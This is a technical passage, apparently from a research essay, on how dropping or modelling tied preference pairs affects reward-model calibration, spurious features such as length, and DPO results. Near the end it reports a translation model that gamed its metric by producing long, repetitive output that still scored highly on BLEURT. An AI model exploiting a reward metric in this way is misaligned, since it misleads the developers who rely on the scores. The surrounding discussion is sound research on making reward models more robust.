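The experiment also doesn't show what happens when a developer with a fixed budget drops ties without replacing them. Someone who collects 32,768 pairs and drops a quarter of them as ties trains on 24,576 clear pairs, but the team replaced the ties with more clear pairs. The team expects that training on fewer pairs would give even worse results than those in the row with 0% ties, but it didn't test this. Judging by accuracy, the loss of data alone would probably matter little, since the models trained with 75% ties saw only 8,192 clear pairs and were still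 about as accurate as those that saw 32,768.

### Labels that never contradict one another

The enormous margins depend on the sampling rule. If the stand-in gives a response an 80% chance of winning, the label can be a win for that response or a tie, but never a win for the other one, so every clear label agrees with the stand-in. Without ties, the labels in the training set never contradict one another, and a model can keep lowering its training loss by increasing its margins. Gemma's loss of 6.48 shows how far the margins grew in two passes through the data.

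Human labels contradict one another. The labellers who compared answers for InstructGPT agreed on only about 73% of comparisons. If similar pairs have opposite labels, a large margin lowers the loss on some of them and raises it on others, so these contradictions limit the margins even when the data contain no ties.

The other experiment in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* compared labels with ties to forced choices that did include contradictions. If the stand-in gave a response an 80% chance of winning, the other response won 20% of the time. The loss was 0.5715 with ties and 0.5736 with forced choices for Llama, and 0.5704 and 0.5709 for Gemma, so contradictory labels kept the models almost as well calibrated as ties did. However, accuracy on RewardBench was about 3.5 points higher with ties for both models. In the experiment on tie shares, by contrast, calibration changed a lot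 and accuracy hardly changed.

Forced choice differs from dropping ties, so this comparison doesn't show what happens when a developer discards human ties. The Rao–Kupper model predicts inflated margins, which give some idea of the size of the effect. With θ = 3 and a true margin of 1, the better response wins 81% of untied comparisons, but only 68% if each tie counts as half a win. This 13-point excess is a real loss of calibration, though far from a margin of 20.

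Some human datasets come closer to the experiment than others. NVIDIA's filter for HelpSteer2-Preference can turn a 70% majority into labels that agree 93% of the time. The more disagreement a developer removes, the less remains to limit the margins. Repeated passes through the data can also let the margins grow if a large network memorizes individual labels.

The ties in the experiment came from a formula, so we can't treat its figures as estimates for human ties. A direct test would be to train one model on human labels that include ties and another on the same labels with the ties removed, then compare both models' predictions with the votes of many people on new pairs. Those people would also need a tie option, because forcing them to choose hides how many are indifferent.

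Part of the damage may also be easy to repair. If all of a model's margins are too large by the same factor, a developer can divide them by that factor, as the team did with its stand-in, without changing any ranking. Finding the divisor takes a modest set of pairs with known vote shares, including ties. A single divisor can't correct margins that are inflated on poems but not on arithmetic. The team didn't report losses after such a correction, so it's unclear how much of the difference between 6.48 and 0.60 would remain.

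### Tests made of clear pairs

RewardBench contains 2,984 prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected response. A model gets the same credit whether it scores the chosen response higher by 0.01 or by 20. Multiplying all of a model's scores by ten would therefore leave its accuracy unchanged, even though a predicted 62% chance that one response is preferred would become 99%. The benchmark also has no tied pairs, for which the correct margin would be zero.

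It makes sense to build tests from clear pairs, because their answers can be checked, while a test based on people's preferences partly measures whose preferences the builders collected. But test after test then leaves out near-equal responses. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) study how written instructions can improve language models that act as judges. One of their tests uses prompts from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with grading criteria. For each prompt, they generated responses until two differed by at least 0.1 on a scale with a maximum of 1. They don't report how the judges do on the closer pairs this rule excluded.

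A calibration test that contains only clear pairs can miss the problem. Suppose a model gives one response in every pair a 90% chance of being preferred, and is right 90% of the time on such a test, so it is perfectly calibrated there. On pairs that people consider tied, the same model would still give one response 90%, when it should give 50%.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports calibration as well as accuracy. Its reward model gives each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9, and the chance that one response beats another is the chance that its rating is higher. The model can also represent ties. If two responses each have a 50% chance of a 7 and a 50% chance of an 8, their ratings are equal half the time. But the training loss rewards only a strictly higher rating for the chosen response, so training on clear pairs reduces the probability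 of equal ratings.

The paper also tests a version trained with extra labels that mark individual responses as good, normal or bad. To measure calibration on RewardBench, the team grouped the ratings into these three levels and calculated the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. For models with 32 billion parameters, the extra labels cut this error from 10.6% to 5.2%. They also lowered accuracy at choosing the better response on RewardBench from 91.3% to 88.9%, so a comparison based only on accuracy would favor the model with worse calibration.

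This calibration error concerns the quality level of single responses, and the test doesn't separate out the pairs on which people disagree. The paper argues that its model can express doubt about ambiguous responses through a wide spread of ratings, and disagreement between annotators through two separate peaks. Showing that it does this would require comparing its predictions with annotators' votes on tied and disputed pairs.

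Ten ordinary reward models scored the two replies about a running routine, and their margins were so small that a typical model gave its preferred reply only about a 55% chance, which is not overconfident. This is weak evidence about ordinary reward models, because it is a single example chosen for its small average margin.

### Prompts with several right answers

The Ties section of RewardBench 2, which has 102 of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts, tests how reward models score equally good responses. Malik and colleagues wrote the prompts by hand with some help from AI models, and checked the answers manually. Each prompt has several right answers and several wrong ones. A request to name a color of the rainbow, for example, has seven right answers.

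In the other five parts of the benchmark, a model has to score the one right response above three wrong ones. Ai2, the research institute that publishes the benchmark, describes the Ties score as a weighted combination of two tests. The ordering test requires every right answer to score higher than every wrong one:

lowest right score > highest wrong score

The gap test compares the distance between right and wrong answers with the spread among the right ones. Taking the distance between the two groups at its narrowest point, it requires

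lowest right score − highest wrong score > highest right score − lowest right score

Any model that passes the gap test on a prompt also passes the ordering test, because the spread on the right-hand side can't be negative. The table shows made-up scores from three models for four answers to the rainbow prompt. Brown is the wrong answer.

| | Red | Green | Violet | Brown | Gap | Spread | Chance that red beats violet |
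|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Model B | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 98% |
| Model C | 30 | 28 | 25 | 10 | 15 | 5.0 | 99% |

All three models pass the ordering test. Model B fails the gap test because it separates red from violet by much more than violet from brown. An ordinary accuracy test wouldn't distinguish it from Model A. In reinforcement learning, Model B would push a language model more strongly towards always answering "red" than away from answering "brown".

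Model C also passes both tests, although it assigns an even higher probability than Model B to red beating violet. Its scores are ten times Model A's, and the Ties score depends only on the relative sizes of the gap and the spread. The Ties score therefore detects arbitrary preferences among right answers if they are large compared with the difference between right and wrong. It doesn't measure calibration, and inflating all of a model's margins by the same factor doesn't lower its score.

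The gap test gets harder as the number of right answers grows. If a reward model's scores for equally right answers vary at random with a standard deviation of σ, the scores of two such answers differ by 1.1σ on average. The average distance between the highest and lowest scores rises to 2.7σ with seven answers and 3.7σ with twenty. The rainbow prompt has seven right answers, so the best-scoring wrong answer would typically have to score more than 2.7σ below the lowest-scoring right one. A reward model whose scores vary a lot at random will therefore fail mostly on prompts with many right answers.

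### How reward models score on Ties

Malik and colleagues list results for 21 leading models of 2025. Their Ties scores range from 67.2 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used as a judge, to 90.6 for a version of LMUnit based on Llama 3.1 70B. The model with the best overall result, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, ranked tenth on Ties with 81.2. A smaller model in the same series, based on Qwen3 4B, scored 96.6 on the part that tests whether responses stay on topic, but only 67.4 on Ties.

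Language models that act as judges can usually compare four responses at once, but a Ties prompt can have more than twenty, so Ai2's code has them rate each response separately. Malik and colleagues observe that such judges tend to give several responses the same rating on a scale from 1 to 10. This helps on the gap test, because right answers with equal ratings have a spread of zero, but it hurts if a wrong answer gets the same rating too. Coarse ratings don't guarantee a good result, since judges have both the highest and the lowest scores in the list.

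The team also trained 120 reward models with the Bradley–Terry loss, varying the starting model, the preference data and the training settings. Two of the best small models, one based on Qwen 2.5 7B and the other on Llama 3.1 8B, had similar overall scores (73.3 and 72.8) but different Ties scores (87.6 and 76.4). The Qwen model's high Ties score came from training on a mixture of two datasets. Training on either dataset alone gave at most 62.4.

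Training settings mattered just as much. With the same starting model and data and three passes through the data, a low learning rate gave a Ties score of 58.2 and a high one gave 31.1. These experiments didn't vary the share of tied pairs in the training data, so they can't show how dropping ties affects the score. Anyone who wants to measure that effect must hold the other choices fixed, because each can move the score by 20 points or more.

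Not everyone who uses the benchmark reports the Ties part. Yue and colleagues left it out because it "does not fit our evaluation setting", leaving 1,763 prompts. Their judges pick the best of four responses, and there is no single best when several are equally right. Their method raised the average for Qwen3-8B from 57.0% to 70.5%, but that average doesn't measure whether the judge became better or worse at recognizing equally right answers. It also covers five parts instead of six, so it isn't directly comparable with overall scores that include Ties.

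A low Ties score didn't hurt the language models when Malik and colleagues used 17 of their reward models for reinforcement learning on Tülu 3 8B. The best average over nine standard tasks, 60.7, came from training with a reward model that scored only 40.3 on Ties. A reward model that scored 31.1 on Ties led to an average of 60.2, and one that scored 62.8 led to 59.8. The comparison is lenient because the team reported the best checkpoint from several training settings for each reward model.

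The result suggests that arbitrary preferences among right answers do little harm if the only goal is a correct answer. Another reason Malik and colleagues included the gap test is that, during reinforcement learning, the push towards correct answers should be stronger than the push towards less variety among them. A language model that has learned to always answer "red" is still correct, so a test of correctness would not detect the change.

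## Near-equal responses and the irrelevant features that come to separate them

Dropping ties removes a larger share of the close pairs than of the distant ones. The table shows the share of comparisons that remain if equal responses tie half the time. In Davidson's model, that tie rate corresponds to ν = 1 in the formula with the factor of 2, or δ = 2 in the formula without it.

| True margin | Rao–Kupper, θ = 3 | Davidson, ν = 1 (δ = 2) |
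|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 58% | 53% |
| 2 | 75% | 61% |
| 3 | 89% | 70% |
| 4 | 95% | 79% |

Dropping ties removes some of the close pairs but leaves many in the data. If a developer collects the same number of comparisons at each of the five margins, pairs of equal responses fall from 20% of the data to 14% under the Rao–Kupper model or 16% under the Davidson model.

The effect of the close pairs that remain after ties are dropped depends on why one response won. If labellers err at random, each of two equal responses wins about half of the remaining comparisons, and these pairs still pull the scores together on average. If labellers instead perceive the longer of two equally good responses as better by 0.5, then under the Rao–Kupper model the longer one wins 35% of comparisons, loses 17% and ties in the rest. It wins 68% of comparisons once ties are dropped, compared with 59%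 if each tie counts as half a win.

Requiring a minimum score gap between paired responses is more drastic, because it removes every close pair, including those with balanced random labels. Pairing the best of many sampled responses with the worst has much the same effect whenever the responses to a prompt vary in quality.

### An inequality and an equation

A clear pair only requires one response to score higher than the other, while a tied pair requires the two scores to match. Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) describe the difference geometrically in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*. If a model's score is a weighted sum of features, a clear pair restricts the weights to one side of a plane, and a tied pair restricts them to the plane itself.

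Suppose a reward model scores a response as a × quality + b × length. Length here is a *spurious feature*, one that goes along with quality in the training data but does not make a response better. The data contain many labels on two pairs. In one, the better response leads by 1 in quality and is also longer by 1. In the other, it leads by 2 in quality and the lengths are equal. Labellers pick the better response 70% of the time in both. The Bradley–Terry fit therefore needs a margin of log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 for each:

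a + b = 0.85

2a = 0.85

The solution is a = b = 0.42, so length counts as much as quality, although no labeller cared about it. More labels would not help, because the percentages would stay the same. Labellers were no surer about the large quality gap than about the small one, so quality alone can't fit both pairs, and the fit gives weight to length as well. If labellers had picked the better response only 60% of the time in the first pair, the fit would have given length no weight.

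Suppose we add a tied pair of equal quality in which one response is longer by 1, with a half label and as many records as each clear pair. No weights fit all three pairs exactly, but the loss is lowest at a = 0.48 and b = 0.17. The weight on length falls by more than half, and the weight on quality rises because length now accounts for less of the preference in the clear pairs.

Pairs with a small but clear quality difference can also limit the weight a model puts on length, if their labels are right. Suppose the better response always wins, its quality lead is always at least g, and lengths differ by up to 1 in either direction. A model with weight a on quality and a positive weight b on length then ranks every pair correctly if b is smaller than g × a. Length can count almost as much as quality without causing an error when g = 1, but at most a tenth as much when g = 0.1. A filter that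 keeps only wide quality gaps therefore removes the pairs that would have exposed a large weight on length. A tied pair is the limiting case, where g is zero and so b must be zero as well.

Reward model scores can also track length when the labels contain no information about quality. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers trained reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data after swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of pairs. With half the pairs swapped, the labels were pure noise, yet the correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 to 0.39. This correlation shows that the score differences were not random, though not how large they were.

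### When unlimited clear pairs leave a spurious weight

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues developed a general theory of this problem in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (ICML 2026). They divide the features of a response into causal ones, which determine its quality, and spurious ones, and assume that changing only the spurious features never changes which response people prefer. They also assume that training changes only the weights on a fixed set of features, that no feature is an exact combination of others, and that margins stay far below 1, where the logistic function is nearly a straight line.

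Under these assumptions, DPO on unlimited clear pairs changes the weights by

θ = (2/β) Σ⁻¹ μ

where μ is the average feature difference between winner and loser, and Σ is the matrix of average products of those differences. Reward model training is the special case with β = 1 and starting weights of zero. With only quality and length, the weight on length is

b = (2/β) × (Q × M_length − C × M_quality) / (Q × L − C²)

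M_length and M_quality are the winners' average leads in length and quality. Q and L are the average squared differences in quality and length, and C is the average product of the quality difference and the length difference.

The theorem states that b is "generically" nonzero if winners tend to be longer or if length differences correlate with quality differences. In the first case length predicts the winner directly, and in the second some of the weight meant for quality goes to length. Length also gains weight in the first training step, which changes each feature's weight in proportion to the winners' average lead in that feature.

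The word "generically" is needed because the formula gives b = 0 when Q × M_length = C × M_quality, which means that winners are longer only as far as their higher quality predicts. This happens when labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with scores that depend on quality alone. Pukdee and colleagues prove that unlimited data then lead to the true probabilities, so length gets no weight, even if longer responses tend to be better. A spurious weight persists when the labels depart from the Bradley–Terry model, as they did in the example with 70% for both pairs.

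Dropping ties can cause such a departure under the Rao–Kupper model, but not under Davidson's. With θ = 3, true margins of 1 and 2 become 1.47 and 2.80, so the second is slightly less than twice the first. In the two-pair example this gives a = 1.40 and b = 0.07, so dropping ties creates a weight on length a twentieth the size of the weight on quality. Labellers who prefer long answers, or training that stops early, could easily do more harm.

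One simulation by Moya and colleagues shows that early training matters. Its labels followed a Bradley–Terry model that used only the causal features. The weights on the spurious features first rose above the predicted level and then drifted down, but they were still above it after 15,000 steps.

Another theorem concerns what happens when the trained model meets a different distribution of responses. It splits the model's shortfall there into an estimation error, which shrinks as the training set grows, and a shift error, which does not. To a first approximation, the change in the training objective caused by length is

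(β/2) × b × (change in the winners' average lead in length)

A weight on length does little damage as long as better answers stay longer by the same amount. It causes errors when better answers become shorter relative to worse ones, and more data from the old distribution can't fix the problem.

### Ties with balanced labels

The ICML paper's remedy is to add pairs that match on causal features and differ on spurious ones. Each pair gets a random winner and uses the ordinary DPO loss, so developers don't need new training code. The random winners add nothing to μ on average, but the pairs add to the spurious part of Σ, which increases the penalty on a large spurious weight.

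If clear pairs make up a share α of the data, and differences are equally spread over all spurious features, the spurious weight that remains, relative to training on clear pairs alone, is at most

αλ / (αλ + (1 − α)s)

where λ is the average squared difference in a spurious feature among clear pairs, and s is the same average among ties. With 30% ties that differ as much as the clear pairs do, up to 70% of the weight can remain. If s is five times λ, the limit falls to 32%. With 10% ties the two limits are 90% and 64%. Simulations of linear models closely matched the formula for s = 5λ.

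The proof also requires that adding ties not strengthen the overall push that clear pairs give towards spurious features. This holds automatically if spurious and causal features are uncorrelated and preferred responses have more of a spurious feature on average. Otherwise, Moya and colleagues assume it. The ties don't have to be exact. In a simulation whose ties had a variance of 0.1 in each causal feature and 5 in each spurious one, the spurious weights still fell about as predicted.

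### A neural network and a hotel guide

The theory assumes fixed features, which real networks don't have. Thornley and colleagues therefore generated causal and spurious features, scrambled them with a fixed random network, and trained a small reward model on the scrambled features. They tested it on data in which the spurious features favored the worse item. After training on clear pairs alone, the model picked the better item only about 25% of the time, well below chance, and accuracy stayed there as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. With ties as a quarter of the data, accuracy rose to about 70%, though this took a training set of about 32,000 pairs.

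This test was harsh because one spurious feature tracked quality more closely than the causal features did. It equalled six times the hidden quality value plus noise of only 0.15, while the causal features had noise of 1.0. A model could therefore predict the training labels well by relying on the spurious feature, and more data of the same kind could hardly have discouraged that.

The language model experiment used Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. Each prompt described two hotels and asked which suited the user better. For example, one hotel cost $98 a night, had 2.5 stars and was 4.6 miles from the convention center, while the other cost $300, had 4 stars and was 1.9 miles away. A formula based on price, distance, stars and amenities determined which hotel was better. Seven other details, such as street number, lobby size and number of employees, did not affect the result but had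 a correlation of 0.99 with hotel quality in training.

The team trained the model with DPO on 5,000 clear pairs, either alone or with ties added to make up 30% of the dataset. In *informative* ties, one hotel had the best value for every irrelevant detail and the other had the worst, in random order. In *uninformative* ties, the irrelevant details followed the tiny difference in quality, so they hardly differed between the hotels. The table gives percent accuracy on three tests of 2,000 pairs each.

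| Training data | Correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pairs only | 92.3 | 74.0 | 64.2 |
| With uninformative ties | 91.2 | 81.9 | 76.9 |
| With ties, 10% of them informative | 90.8 | 84.1 | 81.7 |
| With ties, 25% of them informative | 89.4 | 83.4 | 83.2 |
| With informative ties | 92.4 | 82.9 | 86.7 |

Informative ties raised accuracy on the reversed test from 64% to 87% without lowering it on the ordinary test. An evaluation on data like the training data would not have revealed the problem or the improvement. The ties that labellers report are probably a mixture of informative and uninformative ones, so the middle rows better indicate what a developer could expect from them.

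A small number of ties produced much of the gain. In a separate series of runs, adding about 560 ties to the 5,000 clear pairs (10% of the resulting data) raised accuracy on the reversed test by 11.4 points. Accuracy reached 86.4% with equal numbers of ties and clear pairs.

The models trained with ties also saw more data, about 2,100 extra pairs at a share of 30%. The two kinds of ties came in equal numbers, so the amount of data can't explain the ten-point difference between them. It could explain part of the rise from 64% to 77% with uninformative ties, because no model was trained on 2,100 extra clear pairs for comparison. Thornley and colleagues answer this concern with the persistence theorem and the flat accuracy of the small network. Both make it unlikely that extra clear pairs would have helped much, but this was not measured on the hotel task.

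### Which ties change the model most

A tie has no effect if the model already gives both responses the same score. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, derive the strength of its effect. For a tie with balanced labels, the slope of the loss is

(β/2) × tanh(m/2) × d

where m is the margin that the model currently gives the pair and d is the difference in spurious features. The push grows with the margin and then levels off.

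This suggests an easy way to choose ties. A developer can train on clear pairs, score all the ties, and keep those with the largest margins in either direction, without knowing which features are spurious. On a version of the hotel task, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1% accuracy when the correlation was reversed, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ones. Just 300 chosen ties did better than 750 random ones.

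For a task closer to real data, the team took pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset in which one response is safer, and inserted an emoji a varying number of times, usually more often in the safer response. To make ties, they paired the safer response with a copy that had no emojis. When the pattern was reversed at test time, accuracy was 68.4% with 500 selected ties and 59.3% with 500 random ones.

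Ties with large margins are therefore the most harmful to drop, because they show where the reward model gives very different scores to responses that people consider equal. But human ties need more care than constructed ones, because a large margin on a human tie can also mean that the reward model correctly penalised an error the labeller missed.

### Who decides that two responses are equal?

The hotel experiment used a formula for quality, so the team could construct pairs they knew to be nearly equal. For ordinary responses, someone has to judge whether a pair is nearly equal, and that judge may have the same bias that the ties are supposed to remove.

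Suppose a judge perceives quality + 0.3 × length. If the judge calls two responses tied and one is longer by 1, the longer one must be worse by 0.3 in true quality. Training the scores to match then requires

−0.3a + b = 0

so b settles at 0.3a. If the reward model previously gave length as much weight as quality, this is a large improvement, but the judge's own bias remains. One way to reduce it further is to have more careful judges check the ties than label the clear pairs. This is affordable if a few hundred ties are enough.

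A developer could instead use forced choice, asking judges to look harder at near-equal responses and name a winner. Thornley and colleagues argue that this is riskier, because a slight bias is most likely to decide the winner when the real difference is small. If the longer response keeps winning these close calls, training on the labels increases the weight on length.

Another alternative is to add pairs in which the shorter response is clearly better. Each of these reduces the weight on length more than a tie does, but the developer must know that length is the problem, and too many of them would give the model a preference for short answers. Ties stop reducing the weight once it reaches zero. Ties between responses that differ in many ways also reduce the weights on spurious features that nobody has thought to measure.

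The benchmark is another reason for caution. Its irrelevant details are irrelevant by definition and almost perfectly correlated with quality, whereas in real conversations it is often unclear whether a feature is spurious. For example, length is part of quality for some users because they want a longer answer. The language model is also small, with only about a billion parameters. Moya and colleagues call testing on natural preference data an important next step.

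Researchers training reward models can create ties without asking anyone to judge whether two answers are equally good. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) attach two answers to an unrelated question. Neither answers it, so the pair is labeled a tie however much the two differ in length or style. Together with pairs that have a clear winner and differ in one specific quality, such as factual accuracy, these ties raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%. An earlier method that also uses neutral pairs, *RRM* (2024), raised it from 80.61% to 84.15%. Both methods also add other kinds of pairs, so the gains can't be attributed to the ties alone. Ties between two useless answers also don't directly teach a model to treat two good answers alike.

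### Arbitrary favourites among good answers

Small reward differences between good answers matter more once a language model trains against the reward. Suppose a model names each of the seven colors of the rainbow equally often, and the reward model happens to score "red" 0.2 higher than the other six. That margin corresponds to only a 55% predicted chance that "red" is preferred to any one of the others. But in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of "red" against each other color by exp(0.2/0.1), or 7.4. The share of "red" rises from 14% to 55%, or to 90% with β = 0.05. If the reward model had scored all seven colors equally, their shares would not have changed.

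*SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in video generation. Annotators marked 250,000 videos as pass or fail on criteria such as physical plausibility, and the team paired passing videos with failing ones. The Bradley–Terry loss on these pairs does not limit how much scores vary among the passing videos, so a shortcut feature can give some of them far higher scores than others. A generator trained on the reward then learns to produce videos with that feature.

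To prevent this, Lian and colleagues added pairs of two passing videos with half labels, which concentrated the scores of passing videos near the top of the range. They did not treat two failing videos as tied, because one may be much worse than the other.

Equal scores preserve only the variety that a language model already has. If the model names "red" 80% of the time before reinforcement learning, a reward model that scores all seven colors equally does not push that rate up or down.

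## Does training without ties give better models?

Dropping ties works well enough for production. Meta trained Llama 3 without the closest pairs, Alibaba trained Qwen2 on the best and worst of many samples, and both got strong models. It also makes sense to drop ties because the label on a close pair is often little better than chance, yet the Bradley–Terry loss pushes the two scores apart as if the label were reliable. Xiao and colleagues found that models trained only on pairs of high-scoring responses with similar scores did worse than models trained on pairs with wider gaps. If ties follow Davidson's model, dropping them loses little information, and a smaller dataset takes less time to train on.

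These arguments show that training on a close pair as a win and a loss can do harm. They don't show whether dropping the pair is better than labelling it as a tie, and far fewer experiments address that question.

### Ties added as ordinary wins

Chen and colleagues ran the most direct test of dropping ties. They trained models with DPO both on clear pairs alone and on the same clear pairs plus tied pairs, where one response still had to be labeled as chosen.

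The translation experiments used the 7-billion-parameter model BLOOMZ-mt on Chinese to English and French to English. Each source sentence supplied one clear pair, made of the sampled translations with the highest and lowest BLEURT scores, and one tied pair, made of the two with the closest scores, so half of the combined data were ties. If the scores of the 32 samples per source sentence follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the clear pair is about 4σ apart on average and the tied pair about 0.004σ. (The slides for the final version of the paper give 8 samples, which would put the tied pair about 0.06σ apart.) The data contained no intermediate pairs, such as those in which one translation is slightly but noticeably better.

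For summarization, they trained Pythia 2.8B on TL;DR, a public set of human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. These comparisons had no tie labels, so they first trained a DPO model on the whole set and used its reward margins to find the pairs whose summaries were most similar in quality. They treated these pairs, one in eight of the total, as tied. The combined set was the full dataset, and the clear set was the same data without the tied pairs.

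The team trained each version at many values of β, the weight of the KL penalty, to separate the effect of β from the effect of the ties. The table gives the best score for each treatment and, in brackets, the lowest KL divergence at which a run reached it. Translation scores are BLEURT, and summarization scores are the percentage of 256 summaries that the reward model PairRM ranked above a human-written one. The last two columns come from losses that treat a tie as a third outcome.

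| Task | Before DPO | Clear pairs only | Ties as wins | Rao–Kupper loss | Davidson loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English | 61.6 | 67.1 (29) | 66.6 (18) | 67.1 (12) | 67.1 (13) |
| French–English | 74.8 | 76.5 (11) | 76.4 (9) | 76.6 (13) | 76.6 (10) |
| Summarization | 37.5 | 71.5 (57) | 69.5 (71) | 68.0 (12) | 71.5 (54) |

The table leaves out one Chinese–English run, trained on clear pairs at β = 0.1, which had the highest BLEURT score, 67.7. Its translations were three times as long as the reference translations, and they scored 70.2 on COMET, another automatic metric, well below the model's 77.9 before training. The model had learned to write long, repetitive text that did not lower its BLEURT score. Since BLEURT was also used to label the training pairs, a high BLEURT score is weak evidence of a good translation unless the translation also scores well on another metric.

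Chen and colleagues conclude that including tied pairs in plain DPO hurts task performance. The differences are in that direction, but most are small. In Chinese, training on clear pairs gained 5.5 BLEURT points, while training with ties as wins gained 5.0. The best COMET scores were 81.3 and 80.6, respectively. In French, the gap is 0.1 on BLEURT, and both treatments reach 86.5 on COMET. In summarization, the gap between the best runs is two points, or five summaries out of 256. But training on clear pairs alone also won at all six values of β that the team tried with both datasets, by between 1 and 7 points, so the summarization result is unlikely to be due to chance.

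A developer who compared the two Chinese datasets at a single β could have reached the opposite conclusion. At β = 0.2, the run with ties scored 66.6 on BLEURT and the run without them scored 66.2. Ties helped there because the model trained without them had moved too far from its starting point, and including them reduced the KL divergence from 68 to 36. At β = 0.5, including ties reduced the KL divergence from 51 to 15, but the scores were almost the same (66.4 and 66.5).

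This braking effect follows from the formula for the ideal DPO model. The preference odds for a tied pair are 1, so the ideal model keeps the starting model's odds between the two responses. The effect was strongest in translation, where half the pairs were ties, and weaker in summarization, where one in eight was.

The team used one random seed throughout, and some results vary in ways that β can't explain. In French, the model trained with the Davidson loss produced normal translations at β = 0.3 and β = 0.7, but at β = 0.5 its output was more than four times too long. A difference of a few tenths of a point is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

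### Why arbitrary winners can hurt

In the summarization data, the label on a tied pair was the human annotator's choice. To check that these pairs were close, the team reversed all of their labels and trained again. At β = 0.3, the win rate was 58.6% with the original labels and 60.9% with the reversed ones. Reversing the labels did no harm, so they had contained almost no useful information.

Picking a random winner has the same average effect as using a half label, but it adds noise, and the table shows how much. The entries are the slope of the loss for a tied pair, without the factor β. A plus sign means training widens the margin, and a minus sign means training narrows it. The last two columns use θ = 3 and ν = 1.

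| Current margin | Leader marked as winner | Other response marked as winner | Half label | Rao–Kupper tie | Davidson tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.50 | +0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | +0.12 | −0.88 | −0.38 | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| 4 | +0.02 | −0.98 | −0.48 | −0.94 | −0.38 |

When the margin between two tied responses is 0, picking an arbitrary winner pushes their scores apart. At any other margin, the push is what a half label would give, plus or minus 0.5. This noise averages out over many pairs, but the translation runs used batches of only four pairs, and on average two of those were ties.

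Chen and colleagues didn't test half labels, so their experiment can't show whether plain DPO did worse because the training data included ties at all or because every tie was given a made-up winner. The table gives some reason to suspect the made-up winners. For a tied pair, the half label's pull lies between those of the two tie-aware losses, neither of which lowered the best translation scores. But those losses also treat clear pairs differently from the Bradley–Terry loss, so this is only weak evidence.

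The winners assigned to tied pairs may also have been biased. At β between 0.2 and 0.4, the Chinese–English runs that treated ties as wins produced translations 20% to 30% longer than the references. Translations from the clear-only runs were 9% to 13% too long, as were those from the Rao–Kupper runs, which trained on the same ties but ignored which translation had scored higher. A tendency in BLEURT to favour the longer of two nearly equal translations would produce this pattern. The French runs don't show it, however, as the Rao–Kupper models were the ones whose translations were too long.

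### What a model trained on clear pairs does with a tie

The team also tested the trained models on new ties. They built 3,980 clear pairs and 3,980 tied pairs in the same way from another Chinese–English test set, calculated each model's reward margins on them, and classified the pairs with a Rao–Kupper rule. With θ = 3, a tie is the most probable of the three outcomes when the margin is between −0.85 and 0.85.

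| Training | Margins on ties, β = 0.1 | Margins on ties, β = 1 | Ties recognized, β = 0.1 | Ties recognized, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pairs only | 0.7 ± 13.2 | 0.4 ± 7.9 | 33% | 13% |
| Ties as wins | 0.4 ± 4.8 | 0.2 ± 2.7 | 62% | 32% |
| Rao–Kupper loss | 0.0 ± 1.3 | 0.0 ± 1.7 | 72% | 44% |

The averages are close to zero for every model, as the team had no reason to expect either response to score higher. The models differ in spread, which the table gives as a standard deviation. When two translations were equally good, the clear-only model usually gave one of them a probability near 1 of being better.

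At β = 0.1, the clear-only model learned to write translations three times too long, so its spread of 13.2 is weak evidence about any model that people would use. The result at β = 1 is better evidence because that model translated well. Its margins on ties still had a standard deviation of 7.9. In the Bradley–Terry model, a margin of 7.9 corresponds to a 99.96% chance of winning. A DPO margin is β times the change in the log odds between two responses, so at β = 1 a margin of 7.9 also means that training changed the odds between two equally good translations by a factor of about 2,700.

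Even ties entered as wins helped here, cutting the spread by about two thirds and roughly doubling the share of ties recognized. This would be expected if arbitrary winners act as noisy labels of one half.

The improvement came with lower accuracy on clear pairs. At β = 0.1, the clear-only model classified 87% of them correctly, compared with 72% for the model trained with ties as wins and 75% for the Rao–Kupper model. Part of this drop comes from the sorting rule, which counts a clear pair as misclassified if the model correctly prefers the better translation but only by 0.5, because a margin that small is classed as a tie. When clear and tied pairs are weighted equally, the clear-only model got 60% right and the Rao–Kupper model 73%.

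None of this shows up in the translation scores, where the models trained only on clear preferences did as well as any. A developer who only wants the best translation has little reason to care how the model would rank two equally good ones. That ranking matters more to someone who wants to use the margins directly, for example to filter data or to decide when a second opinion is worth getting.

### Ties as a third outcome

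With the tie-aware losses, Chen and colleagues could add the same tied pairs without the earlier fall in the best translation scores. The advantage was clearest in Chinese–English, where both losses matched the best BLEURT score from clear pairs alone at less than half the KL divergence, and their best COMET score was almost the same (81.1 against 81.3). However, the team didn't try clear pairs alone with a β above 1.55. At that value the KL divergence was still 29, and a higher β might have reduced it further without lowering the score.

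French–English gives a fairer comparison because its clear-only runs reach a low KL divergence from the starting model. At a divergence of about 11, the clear-only model scored 86.5 on COMET and 38.9 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. The Davidson model scored 86.3 and 37.8 at a slightly lower divergence. The Rao–Kupper model scored 85.8 and 31.3, with translations 20% too long. All three had nearly the same BLEURT score. So for French–English, dropping the ties was at least as good as modelling them at similar divergence.

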